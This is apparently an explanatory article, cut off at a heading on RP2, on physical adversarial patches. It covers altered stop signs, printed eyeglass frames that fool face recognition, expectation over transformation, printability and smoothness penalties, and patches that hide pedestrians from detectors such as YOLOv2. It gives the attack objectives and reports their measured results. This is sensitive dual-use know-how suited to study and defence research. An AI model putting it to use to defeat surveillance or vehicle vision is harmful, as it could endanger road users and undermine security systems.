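# Physical adversarial patches for stop signs and other objects, and why varied targets such as people are harder

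## Adversarial patches, object detectors and variety within a class

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that makes an image-recognition system mislabel or miss an object or person that people nearby still recognise easily. It may be a poster, a few stickers on a road sign, or a square of cardboard held in front of the body. Early physical attacks targeted stop signs and single household objects, which look nearly the same every time a camera films them. In 2019 three researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium turned to people, and argued that people pose a different problem because they differ so much from one another.

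Patches are one kind of adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input that is designed to make a model err but still resembles a valid input to a human. In the best-known case, GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, correctly labelled a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow and colleagues then changed the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the network labelled the result a gibbon with high confidence.

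The attack on the panda picture produces $x' = x + r$, where $x$ is the original image and $r$ is a tiny change that may affect every pixel. A patch attack can change pixels to any colour, but only within one region. It produces $x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,p$, where $p$ is the pattern and the mask $m$ equals 1 inside that region and 0 elsewhere.

To add the faint correction $r$, an attacker normally needs access to the image after the camera has recorded it. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, consider it more realistic to assume that the attacker controls only the objects in front of the lens. A patch suits that situation because anyone can print it and carry it into the scene, but it usually covers only a small part of the object, and the rest still looks exactly like a stop sign or a person.

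### Computing a patch

When engineers train a neural network, they show it labelled images and adjust its weights, the millions of numbers that determine its output, until its errors become rare. An attacker uses the same machinery but freezes the weights and adjusts the pixels of the patch. In simplified form the attacker looks for

$$\min_{p}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S\big(f_\theta(x_i \oplus p)\big),$$

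where $x_i \oplus p$ is the $i$-th image with the patch pasted in, $f_\theta$ is the network with its fixed weights $\theta$, and $S$ is the score that the attacker wants to lower, for instance the network's confidence that the image contains a person. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for tracing an output back to its causes, yields for every pixel the direction of change that would lower $S$. The optimiser moves all the patch's pixels a little in those directions and repeats the cycle. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, the KU Leuven paper, started from random pixel values and let the process do the rest. Most physical attacks add further terms and random distortions so that the pattern survives printing and filming.

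The average over $N$ images matters because, with a single image, the optimiser can find a pattern that works only in that image.

This procedure needs the model's full structure and all its weights, which is called white-box access. Such access is often easy to get. For example, Redmon and Farhadi (2016), who introduced the detector YOLOv2 in *YOLO9000*, put their code and trained models online. In a black-box attack, the attacker can observe only the model's outputs. One option is to compute the patch on a different model and hope that it also works on the target. Researchers call this transfer, and its success varies a good deal. A stop-sign poster that Eykholt and colleagues computed on YOLOv2 also defeated a differently built detector, Faster R-CNN, more often indoors than outdoors. Thys and colleagues report that their patches for people do not transfer well to Faster R-CNN.

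### Classifiers and detectors

A classifier assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list and gives the whole image the most likely one. Its designers assume that the image contains something to label, and the image is usually cropped so that the object fills most of it. An object detector takes in an entire scene and returns anywhere from zero to many boxes, each with a label and a confidence score.

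To fool a classifier, an attacker only has to shift probability from one label to another. Eykholt and colleagues explain that a detector is harder to attack because many boxes could each report the object, and the pattern has to affect all of them. The object can also be anywhere in the scene, and its size in the image changes with its distance from the camera. However, an attacker can try to make a detector detect nothing where the object stands, a result that an ordinary classifier cannot produce. Eykholt and colleagues call this a disappearance attack.

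Two detectors carry most of the early evidence, and their outputs determine what an attacker has to lower.

### YOLOv2

YOLO stands for "You Only Look Once", because the detector passes the image through a single network only once. The network reduces the image by a factor of 32 in each direction, so a 416 × 416 pixel input becomes a 13 × 13 grid of cells, and a 608 × 608 pixel input becomes a 19 × 19 grid. Each cell predicts five boxes, starting from five standard shapes called anchor boxes. Redmon and Farhadi obtained these shapes by grouping the boxes in their training data into clusters of similar proportions.

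For each box the network outputs four numbers for position and size ($t_x, t_y, t_w, t_h$), one for objectness ($t_o$), and one for every class it can recognise. The box follows from the first four:

$$b_x = \sigma(t_x) + c_x,\quad b_y = \sigma(t_y) + c_y,\quad b_w = a_w e^{t_w},\quad b_h = a_h e^{t_h}.$$

Here $(c_x, c_y)$ is the corner of the cell, and $a_w$ and $a_h$ are the width and height of the anchor box. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, which keeps the centre of the box inside its cell. The other two formulas stretch or shrink the anchor box to fit.

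The objectness score is $\sigma(t_o)$. Redmon and Farhadi trained it to estimate the probability that the box contains an object of any kind, multiplied by how well the box fits that object. They measure the fit by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. The class scores estimate how probable it is that the object is a person, a dog or a stop sign, if the box contains an object. With the 80 classes of COCO, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, each box has 85 numbers. A 19 × 19 grid yields 1,805 boxes per image.

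Almost all of those boxes are useless, and two filters remove them. The first multiplies the objectness score by the highest class score and discards the box if the product is below a detection threshold. For example, a box around a pedestrian with an objectness of 0.8 and a "person" score of 0.9 has a product of 0.72, so it stays. If a patch lowers the objectness to 0.2, the product drops to 0.18. A threshold of 0.25, which Eykholt and colleagues give as YOLOv2's default, would then remove the box, and the detector would no longer report the pedestrian. The box would survive the threshold of 0.1 that they used in their own experiments. Thys and colleagues evaluated their patches at 0.4. A higher threshold makes disappearance attacks easier because the patch doesn't have to lower the score as far, so success rates from papers with different thresholds are not directly comparable.

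The second filter, non-maximum suppression, removes duplicates, because a detector usually predicts several neighbouring boxes for the same object. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes others that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box left. If a patch lowers the score of only the best box, the filter keeps a neighbour that it would otherwise have deleted as a duplicate, and the detector still finds the object. The patch therefore has to push every box on the object below the threshold.

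### Faster R-CNN

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) divides detection into two stages that share most of their computation. In the first stage, a region proposal network evaluates nine anchor boxes at each position in the image's features, in three sizes and three proportions. It gives each box an objectness score, here an estimate of whether the box holds an object of any class or only background, and adjusts the box's edges. An image of 1000 × 600 pixels has roughly 20,000 anchor boxes. Non-maximum suppression, which at this stage deletes any box that has an IoU above 0.7 with a higher-scoring box, leaves about 2,000. In the standard setting, at most 300 of the best-scoring boxes go on to the second stage.

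The second stage examines each proposal separately, assigns it a class or rejects it as background, and refines the box once more. The detector can therefore miss an object at either stage, because the object's proposals rank too low to go forward or because the second stage rejects them. When Ren and colleagues passed on only the 100 best-scoring proposals, the detector reached 55.1% on the usual accuracy measure, compared with 44.6% when they drew 100 proposals at random.

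### Recall and average precision

That accuracy measure combines recall and precision. Recall is the share of the objects present that the detector finds. Precision is the share of its reported boxes that are correct, meaning that they have the right label and their IoU with the annotator's box reaches a set level, often 0.5. Lowering the detection threshold keeps more boxes, which raises recall but usually lowers precision because more of the boxes are wrong. Plotting precision against recall for every possible threshold gives a curve, and average precision (AP) is essentially the area under it. The mean AP over all classes is called mAP, although many authors call this AP too. COCO's main measure is stricter because it also averages over IoU levels from 0.50 to 0.95. In Redmon and Farhadi's results for COCO, YOLOv2 scores 44.0 at the single level of 0.5 and 21.6 on the stricter measure.

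Recall can rise while average precision falls. When Redmon and Farhadi added anchor boxes to an intermediate version of their detector, recall rose from 81% to 88% while mAP fell from 69.5 to 69.2. Recall at a fixed threshold is a more direct measure of a disappearance attack, because it depends on how many objects the detector misses and is unaffected by false alarms. Experimenters who film a single sign often report the share of video frames in which the detector fails to find it, which is one minus the recall over those frames.

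### The detectors of 2026

On PASCAL VOC 2007, an older benchmark with 20 classes, Redmon and Farhadi measured almost equal accuracy for YOLOv2 (76.8 mAP) and the better version of Faster R-CNN (76.4), at 67 frames per second against 5. Both are far less accurate than recent detectors. On COCO's strict measure, YOLOv2 scored 21.6. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, report between 40.9 and 57.5 for the five sizes of YOLO26, the latest release in the YOLO series from the company Ultralytics. Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025), in *RF-DETR*, report more than 60 for their largest model. The newer models were tested on different images from YOLOv2, but that can't explain such a large gap.

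Jocher and colleagues describe the YOLO family as the most widely deployed real-time detectors in industry. This is plausible, though it is a vendor's claim about its own products. The main alternatives are detection transformers such as RT-DETR, D-FINE, DEIM and RF-DETR, and open-vocabulary detectors such as Grounding DINO and YOLO-World, which search for whatever a user names in words. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2025) also describes a coming YOLO27, whose larger versions adopt the transformer design, but the results for that model are still preliminary. The survey *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still recommends Faster R-CNN where accuracy matters most.

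The newer designs also differ internally. YOLO26 can produce its final boxes without non-maximum suppression, and the detection transformers generally use neither that step nor hand-designed anchor boxes. An attack built around YOLOv2's grid would need a new objective for such models, and a success rate from 2018 is weak evidence of how it would do against them until someone repeats the test.

### Views, members and scenes

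A patch is of little use if it works only in the images on which the attacker computed it. How far it has to generalise depends on what changes between those images and the camera's, and three things can change: the object $o$, the view $v$ and the scene $s$. The attacker's aim then becomes

$$\min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{o,\,v,\,s}\Big[S\big(f_\theta(I(o, v, s, p))\big)\Big],$$

where $I(o, v, s, p)$ is the image of object $o$ with patch $p$, from view $v$ in scene $s$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over whatever varies.

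Viewing variation is change in how a single object looks to the camera. A car's camera may film a stop sign from thirty feet away and then from five, or head-on and then from the side. In the footage, the sign grows, tilts and changes in brightness, but it is still the same red octagon with four letters.

Intra-class variety is the difference in appearance between members of the same class. For example, one pedestrian may wear a long black coat and another a white T-shirt and shorts. Changes in distance, angle or light cannot make the first look like the second, but a patch designed to fool person detectors has to work on both.

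A change of scene alters an object's surroundings but not the object itself, as when the same stop sign appears in front of a brick wall on one street and trees on another. Surroundings can affect detection because a detector processes the whole image and can use context. Wiyatno and colleagues call an attack universal if a single alteration confuses the model on all or most inputs, whatever they show. A universal patch therefore has to work even when the object and the scene are both new.

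According to Thys and colleagues, earlier attacks had all targeted classes with "almost no intra-class variety", such as stop signs, and had used the object's known structure to generate the patch. Those attacks mainly had to withstand changes in how the object was viewed. People also differ from one another in appearance, and Thys and colleagues were, to the best of their knowledge, the first to attempt this kind of attack on such a varied target.

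## How a printed pattern is made to survive the camera

An attacker who computes a pattern on stored images controls every pixel value exactly, but a printer can only approximate the requested colours. The printed pattern looks smaller from a distance and compressed from an angle, and sun or shade shifts all its colours together. The camera's sensor adds noise and may miss very small differences. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, add that the attacker cannot control the background, which changes as the camera moves, and that dirt may cover part of the lens or the object.

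*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) measures how much of a patch's effect is lost in printing and filming. Object detectors had an average confidence of 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with a patch pasted in digitally, and 0.90 with the same patches printed as stickers, so printing and filming removed more than three quarters of the effect. Printing changed an average of 99.34% of a patch's pixels, although that figure does not measure how large the changes were. Pixel values also fluctuated from moment to moment under controlled conditions.

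### Photographs of printed images

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested how much of this damage an ordinary attack can withstand if it makes no allowance for the camera. They altered images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing each pixel by at most $\epsilon$ on the usual scale from 0 to 255. They printed the images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, roughly head-on in normal indoor light, and gave the cropped pictures to the classifier Inception v3.

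Their simplest attack, the "fast" method, takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big),$$

where $J$ measures the classifier's error on the correct label $y$. Each pixel moves by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the error. The "basic iterative" method takes many small steps and recalculates the direction after each one. The "least-likely class" method also takes small steps, but towards the label that the classifier considers least probable. For $\epsilon = 16$ and 102 randomly chosen images per attack, the results were:

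| Attack | Accuracy on digital images | Accuracy on photographs | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The destruction rate is the share of successful digital attacks that no longer work after printing and photographing. The least-likely class method was almost perfect on digital images but was the weakest of the three methods after the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues explain that iterative methods find subtler changes, which the camera erases more easily. Smaller changes also survived less often. At $\epsilon = 8$, the destruction rate rose to 33.3% for the fast method and 86.3% for the least-likely class method.

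They also selected images on which the digital attack had produced a wrong label with at least 80% confidence. For both iterative methods, the destruction rate was higher on these images than on random ones at all four values of $\epsilon$ they tried, although one would expect high-confidence attacks to be the sturdiest. The high confidence apparently depended on exact combinations of pixel values that printing destroyed.

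Kurakin and colleagues applied simple distortions to 1,000 images by computer to find out which part of the process undid the attacks. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid far more, up to 80–90% for the iterative methods.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the test and reported that printing destroyed the effect of both fast and iterative attacks computed purely on screen. This disagrees with Kurakin and colleagues' result for the fast method, but the printout held only six images, so the disagreement may not mean much. But in the same paper, attacks computed using the classifier's predictions on real photographs of the prints often reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero.

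### Printed eyeglass frames

Printers are poor at reproducing faint changes to every pixel. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues fooled a face-recognition network every time by digitally altering whole faces, with an average change of 1.7 per pixel. But printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel. They therefore confined the changes to a pair of eyeglass frames, which covered about 6.5% of the face image, and allowed large changes of colour there.

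A wearer could aim to be mistaken for anyone else ("dodging") or for a particular person ("impersonation"). For impersonation they solved

$$\min_{r}\; \sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(f(x + r),\, c_t\big) + \kappa_1\, TV(r) + \kappa_2\, NPS(r).$$

Here $r$ is the change to the frames, $X$ is a set of photographs of the wearer, and $\ell$ is small when the network $f$ identifies the wearer as the target person $c_t$. The sum over $X$ favours a pattern that works across small changes of pose and expression. Of the last two terms, which are weighted by the constants $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$, one penalises abrupt differences between pixels and the other penalises colours that the printer cannot reproduce. Because real glasses slip, the program also shifted the frames by up to three pixels and turned them by up to four degrees at every step.

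Three of the paper's four authors wore the printed frames to test them against two networks, one that could recognise 10 people and another that could recognise 143. Dodging worked in at least 97% of the images in five of the six combinations of wearer and network. In the sixth, the standard frames failed on every image, but larger frames that covered 10% of the image worked in 80%. That wearer was the only person with glasses in the smaller network's training photographs, and Sharif and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to associate glasses with him.

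Impersonation was less reliable. Four of the six attempts succeeded in about 88% to 100% of the images, but the other two in only about 16%. A real access system might also reject any match below a set probability. When Sharif and colleagues applied thresholds of 0.85 for the smaller network and 0.90 for the larger one, a male author's success rate in posing as the actress Milla Jovovich to the smaller network fell from 87.87% to 48.48%. The success rates of the two weak impersonations, one against each network, fell to zero.

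The test conditions were mild. The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads only slightly. The sample of three people was also very small. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020), a review of research on adversarial attacks, found that such small samples were common, that physical tests were minimal and that papers gave few details about the people involved. A follow-up by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019), reports frames that are more robust than those of earlier methods.

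Although the targets were people, each pair of frames had to work for only one person. The program computed each pair from photographs of its intended wearer, and no one tested whether it would work for anyone else.

### Expectation over transformation

Sharif and colleagues built tolerance mainly from a collection of photographs. Expectation over transformation (EOT) generates the variety by computer instead. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, who introduced the method, start from the usual objective for a single image:

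$$\max_{x'}\; \log P(y_t \mid x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert < \epsilon.$$

$P(y_t \mid x')$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the attacker's chosen label $y_t$, and the condition keeps $x'$ close to the original image $x$. The formula includes only one view of the object, so the score stays the same even if the pattern stops working when the camera tilts by five degrees.

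The camera, however, delivers a transformed version $t(x')$, where $t$ may rotate, shrink, darken or blur the image. The attacker doesn't know in advance which $t$ will occur but can choose a distribution $T$ of plausible ones and maximise the average over it:

$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y_t \mid t(x')\big) - \lambda\, d\big(t(x'),\, t(x)\big)\Big].$$

The second term replaces the fixed limit on the size of the change. It measures the colour difference $d$ between the altered and the original object as they would appear in the camera image, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to that difference.

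No computer can evaluate every possible view, so the program estimates the average from a sample. For the first term, it draws $K$ transformations at each step and averages the resulting directions of change:

$$g \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_{x'} \log P\big(y_t \mid t_k(x')\big).$$

The algorithm then adjusts the pattern and draws new transformations for the next step. Backpropagation has to pass through each transformation $t_k$ as well as the classifier, so every transformation must be differentiable. For flat images, Athalye and colleagues used transformations of the form $t(x) = Ax + b$, which cover changes such as rotation, scaling and brightness. For a solid object, $x$ is the texture wrapped around its surface, and a rendering program calculates how the object looks from a given position. Each pixel of the rendered view is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant,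 so the transformation has the same form, with new weights for each pose.

The classifier (again Inception v3) gave the attacker's label in an average of 96.4% of random views of 1,000 flat images with randomly chosen target labels. The views included rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way and sizes from 0.9 to 1.4 times the original. For 200 combinations of a simulated 3D object and a target label, the average was 83.4%, and the rate varied much more from case to case.

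Athalye and colleagues then had two objects, a turtle and a baseball, made on a colour 3D printer and took 100 photographs of each while walking around it. Inception v3 labelled the turtle a rifle in 82% of the photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16% and labelled it correctly in 2%. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59%, gave it another wrong label in 31% and labelled it correctly in 10%. It had labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

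For these objects, $T$ included every rotation, brightness from half to double, camera noise and random errors in each colour channel. Distance varied only from 2.5 to 3.0 units in the rendering program, a factor of 1.2, whereas a car that approaches a sign from thirty feet to five changes the distance by a factor of six. The turtle is therefore strong evidence that a pattern can withstand rotation and changes of light, but weaker evidence that it can withstand changes of distance.

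Athalye and colleagues found that making a pattern tolerate a wider range of transformations generally requires a more visible change to the object, and that solid objects generally need larger changes than flat images. If the range is too wide, no pattern will work. In their extreme example, $t$ replaces each pixel with a random value, so what the attacker prints has no effect.

EOT soon became a standard part of physical attacks. Chen and colleagues used it in ShapeShifter, their attack on stop-sign detection. Thys and colleagues applied the same idea to their patches for people, randomly varying each patch's size, brightness and contrast, adding random noise, and rotating it by up to 20 degrees each way.

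### Why a good average is no guarantee

A high average can hide complete failure in some views. Suppose that an attack margin measures how far a pattern pushes the model past the point of error, so that a positive margin means success and a negative one failure. Three patterns have these margins at three distances:

| Pattern | Near | Middle | Far | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −1 | −1 | 0.33 | −1 |
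| B | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.50 | +0.5 |
| C | +4 | −1 | −1 | 0.67 | −1 |

Averaging ranks B above A, as the attacker would want. But it ranks C above both, even though C fails at two of the three distances and B fails at none, because C's large surplus at close range outweighs its failures at the other two.

The choice of score can reduce this problem. Athalye and colleagues average the logarithm of a probability, which can never exceed zero, so extra success in an easy view soon adds almost nothing. If there are only two labels and the attacker's label has probability $\sigma(m)$ for a margin $m$, the average of $\log \sigma(m)$ is −0.47 for B and −0.88 for C, so B scores higher. A rare failure can still have little effect on the average. With ten distances, a pattern with a margin of +4 at nine and −1 at the tenth scores −0.15, well above a pattern that succeeds narrowly at all ten.

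Another remedy is to optimise for the worst view. *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2022) reports that objects computed with EOT still failed under some transformations. Its alternative, maxima over transformation (MaxOT), solves

$$\min_{p}\; \max_{t}\; L\big(t(p)\big),$$

where $L$ is high when the attack fails. The program searches for the transformations that harm the pattern most and then adjusts the pattern to withstand them. In the table above, this rule would choose B because its lowest margin is the highest.

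*Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) treats EOT as the special case in which every transformation has equal weight. Its own method adjusts the weights during the attack. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, this raised the share of attacks that succeeded under every tested transformation by 9.39% on average. This worst-case method still covers only the transformations that the attacker included. Athalye and colleagues state that EOT also gives no guarantee outside the chosen distribution of transformations.

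Printed patches work less well at some distances and angles. *MVPatch* (2023) used 3,984 images taken at distances of one to four metres. Its new patch hid the wearer in 71.67% of cases at one metre and less often farther away. Two of the other designs it tested did best at two metres, and rotation also weakened the patches. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) still finds the strongest effect between 1 and 1.5 metres with the wearer facing the camera, whereas many surveillance cameras film people from much farther away.

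### Colours that a printer can reproduce

Screens describe a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue, each between 0 and 1. A printer can reproduce only some of these combinations, its gamut. The non-printability score (NPS) that Sharif and colleagues introduced discourages the optimiser from using the others. For a pixel of colour $q$ and a set $C$ of printable colours, it is

$$NPS_{\text{product}}(q) = \prod_{c \in C} |q - c|,$$

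added up over all the pixels of the pattern. If $q$ is itself printable, one of the factors is zero and so is the score. Thys and colleagues replaced the product with the distance to the nearest printable colour:

$$NPS_{\text{min}}(q) = \min_{c \in C} |q - c|.$$

If a printer can produce only the greys 0, 0.5 and 1, a pixel of 0.6 has a product score of $0.6 \times 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.024$ and a minimum score of 0.1. A pixel of 0.1 is also 0.1 away from the nearest printable grey, so it has the same minimum score. But its product score is $0.1 \times 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.036$, which is 50% higher, even though the printer would have to shift both pixels by the same amount. The minimum score is easier to interpret because it depends only on that shift, while the product score also depends on the distances to colours the printer would not use.

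To obtain $C$, Sharif and colleagues printed a colour chart, photographed it and reduced more than 10,000 colours in the photograph to 30 representative ones. "Printable" therefore means a colour that the camera records from a print, which depends on the camera and lighting as well as the ink.

Printers also reproduce colours inaccurately within their gamut. If a printer makes every grey 0.1 darker, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, it has to be sent 0.7 to print 0.6. Sharif and colleagues mapped such errors and used the map to correct the finished pattern. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) describes a small neural network that learns the shift from photographed colour charts, so the optimiser can use the predicted colours from the start. Athalye and colleagues included random colour errors in EOT instead of predicting the error. That suited their 3D printer,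 whose colours varied from one print to the next, but they expected that a more exact model of the gamut would have allowed a less visible pattern.

A patch limited to printable colours can be stronger than one free to use any colour. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) compared the two kinds, using a printer's measured colour range as the limit, for patterns that a camera sees from almost directly above. Against six segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image, the printable patch was clearly stronger on three and probably on two more. The unrestricted patch was reliably stronger on another segmentation model, one that accepts any choice of labels, and on two of four object detectors. Neither kind had much effect on any detector, so the study is weak evidence about detection.

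### Smooth patterns

Total variation measures how abruptly a pattern changes from one pixel to the next. If $a$ is the difference in value between a pixel and the one below it, and $b$ the difference between that pixel and the one to its right, then

$$TV(p) = \sum_{\text{pixels}} \sqrt{a^2 + b^2}.$$

In a strip one pixel high, this is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. The strip 0, 1, 0, 1 scores 3, and the strip 0, 0, 1, 1 scores 1, although both contain two black and two white pixels.

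The smoother strip, 0, 0, 1, 1, keeps its contrast over a greater distance. If the camera moves back until each of its pixels covers two pixels of the print, it records roughly the average of each pair. From 0, 1, 0, 1 it records 0.5, 0.5, which is a uniform grey. From 0, 0, 1, 1 it records 0, 1, which has the full contrast. Blur from poor focus or movement has a similar effect because it also mixes neighbouring pixels. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and *Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector* (2022) notes that this can weaken an attack considerably. Blur, noise and JPEG compression also undid most of the iterative attacks in the experiments by Kurakin and colleagues.

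Sharif and colleagues' second reason for the penalty is that smooth frames look less suspicious, because natural images consist mostly of areas where colour changes gradually.

A heavier penalty is not always better, because a completely uniform patch has a total variation of zero but no pattern with which to fool a model. The attacker has to balance smoothness against attack strength. Thys and colleagues set the weights by experiment. Sharif and colleagues also found values that worked, but the computation was too slow for a broad search. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals* considered whether printable colours had helped by making the patterns duller and smoother, but results from eleven further patches did not support that explanation.

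### Synthetic distortions and real photographs

Attackers can get the varied views for the optimisation by distorting a stored image or by photographing the real object many times. Eykholt and colleagues argue in their 2017 paper that synthetic distortions may miss subtle physical effects, so their method, RP2, combines synthetic changes with photographs of road signs taken at different distances, angles and light levels. Athalye and colleagues object that taking and preparing these photographs for every new object takes a lot of work and is sometimes infeasible. The approach is also hard to extend to three-dimensional objects, because a photograph does not show directly how each point of the texture affects the image.

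Photographs of an unaltered object capture real light and perspective, but they contain no printing errors because the program adds the pattern digitally. Sharif and colleagues likewise photographed their wearers without the printed frames, and relied on the non-printability score (NPS) and the colour map to account for printing errors.

Jan and colleagues tried to close this gap with a method called D2P ("digital to physical"). According to *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), they printed a large set of images, photographed the prints and trained a network to predict the photograph from the digital original. They then applied EOT to the predicted photographs. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) recommends the technique because EOT cannot cover every physical change. The 2024 repetition of the printing experiment went further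 by using the real printer and camera, which required taking 113 photographs by hand.

Purely synthetic views can work for road signs too. In *Natural AE*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2020) simulated distance by shrinking the sign and adding more blur at smaller sizes. They also varied angle, light and camera noise and pasted the sign onto random backgrounds. They then photographed the printed signs from 45 positions, at one to five metres. One sign fooled Faster R-CNN in 73.33% of the positions indoors and 60.00% outdoors, while another did so in 57.78% indoors and 80.00% outdoors. Xue and colleagues believe the camera missed the second sign's fainter changes in the dim indoor light, and that their lighting settings had made the first sign more suitable for dark conditions. That is plausible, but the signs differed in several settings, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

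None of these experiments settles whether photographs or synthetic views are better, because Athalye and colleagues tested toys and Eykholt and colleagues tested road signs. The results suggest that real data matters most when the changes must be too faint for people to notice, which leaves the attacker much less room for error. In the 2024 experiment, such changes worked only after the optimisation had included the real printer and camera. Simulating coarse random colour errors was enough for the turtle, whose texture could change visibly.

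### The object stays the same

EOT, the two penalties and the photographed training views deal with changes in view or printing errors. In the notation of the previous section, they average over the view $v$, and sometimes over the scene $s$, while the object $o$ stays fixed or varies only as much as one stop sign differs from another. The turtle's texture, for example, had to work from every side of one turtle, but nobody tried it on a turtle of a different shape.

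An attacker can use the same mathematics to average over different objects, but the examples are harder to get. A program can produce a thousand tilted, darkened or blurred versions of a stop sign from a single picture, because simple formulas describe those changes. No simple formula turns one pedestrian into another, so the attacker needs pictures of many people.

A perturbation that works across many images also does not necessarily survive changes of view. In preliminary experiments, Athalye and colleagues found that such universal perturbations were no more inherently robust to these changes than ordinary attacks on one image.

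## The first road-sign attacks on image classifiers and the dispute over them

Stop signs are a good first target for a physical attack because they all share one design and a car that misses one may cause a crash. In summer 2017, two groups of American researchers published conflicting results. A group at the University of Illinois found that altered stop signs fooled a vision model only from certain distances. A team from Berkeley, Michigan, Washington and Stony Brook made altered signs that fooled a classifier from almost every position they tried. The groups had used different attacks and different kinds of model, and the dispute that followed was largely about which difference mattered.

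### Printed signs at two distances

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, photographed stop signs from a car and cropped 100 of the pictures down to the sign. They made three altered versions of each, meant to fool a YOLO detector. Two came from the fast and iterative methods that Kurakin and colleagues had tested, and the third from L-BFGS, an optimiser that looks for a small change with the desired effect. They allowed large changes, up to 51 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale for the fast method, to show that even a strong attack would fail. They printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the prints were small, these distances correspond to a few metres from a real sign.

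Like Kurakin and colleagues, they measured the destruction rate, the share of successful digital attacks that fail after printing and photographing, so a high rate is bad for the attacker. For YOLO the results were:

| Version of the sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% | – | – |
| Fast | 57% | 29% | 78% | 82% |
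| Iterative | 29% | 27% | 32% | 86% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% | 51% | 93% |

The iterative attack was the strongest at close range, with a destruction rate of only 32%, but the rate rose to 86% at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues attribute the rise to the pattern's fine detail, which the camera could no longer resolve from farther away.

The detection rates make this result less clear-cut. YOLO detected almost the same share of the iterative attack's signs at both distances, 29% and 27%, but its detection rate for unaltered signs fell from 65% to 28%, so at 1.5 metres it missed most signs, altered or not. The published destruction rates match 21 of the 65 signs whose unaltered prints YOLO detected at the shorter distance, and 24 of the 28 at the longer one. Those 24 signs are evidence that the pattern had stopped working, but they come from a small group that was unusually easy to detect.

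Lu and colleagues also attacked a traffic-sign classifier, using 30 other photographs. The fast method became more effective with distance, as its destruction rate fell from 70% at 0.5 metres to 22% at 1.5 metres. They suggest that the patterns computed on this classifier were coarser and so easier for the camera to record from farther away. On their account, each pattern works best at a particular distance.

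Lu and colleagues then attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely made a mistake on the altered signs. In one run it detected a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in all the others, which they attributed to low resolution and ordinary detection error. They argued that a car could take a majority vote over successive frames, so a pattern that worked only briefly would do little harm.

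The attack had two weaknesses. It pushed all of YOLO's outputs towards zero, including those for box position, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this wasted effort on outputs that did not matter. It also computed each pattern from a single picture, without trying to make it work at other distances. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary attacks are fragile, but leaves open whether an attacker who plans for changes of view would do better.

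Other researchers quickly raised this point. In Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*, Ian Goodfellow said that the altered signs clearly did interfere with the detector, and Nicolas Papernot expected a more sophisticated attacker to design a pattern that worked from several angles. David Forsyth, one of Lu's co-authors, told Quartz that the correct conclusion was "more research is needed". Within days OpenAI published a pattern of the kind Papernot expected. Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, first confirmed that ordinary attacks are fragile, since enlarging an altered picture of a cat by 0.2% restored the correct label. He then optimised the picture over random changes of scale, rotation and position, an early use of expectation over transformation (EOT), and it still fooled the classifier under all of these changes. However,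 he tested a picture of a cat on a classifier, whereas Lu and colleagues had asked about road signs and detectors.

### How RP2 works

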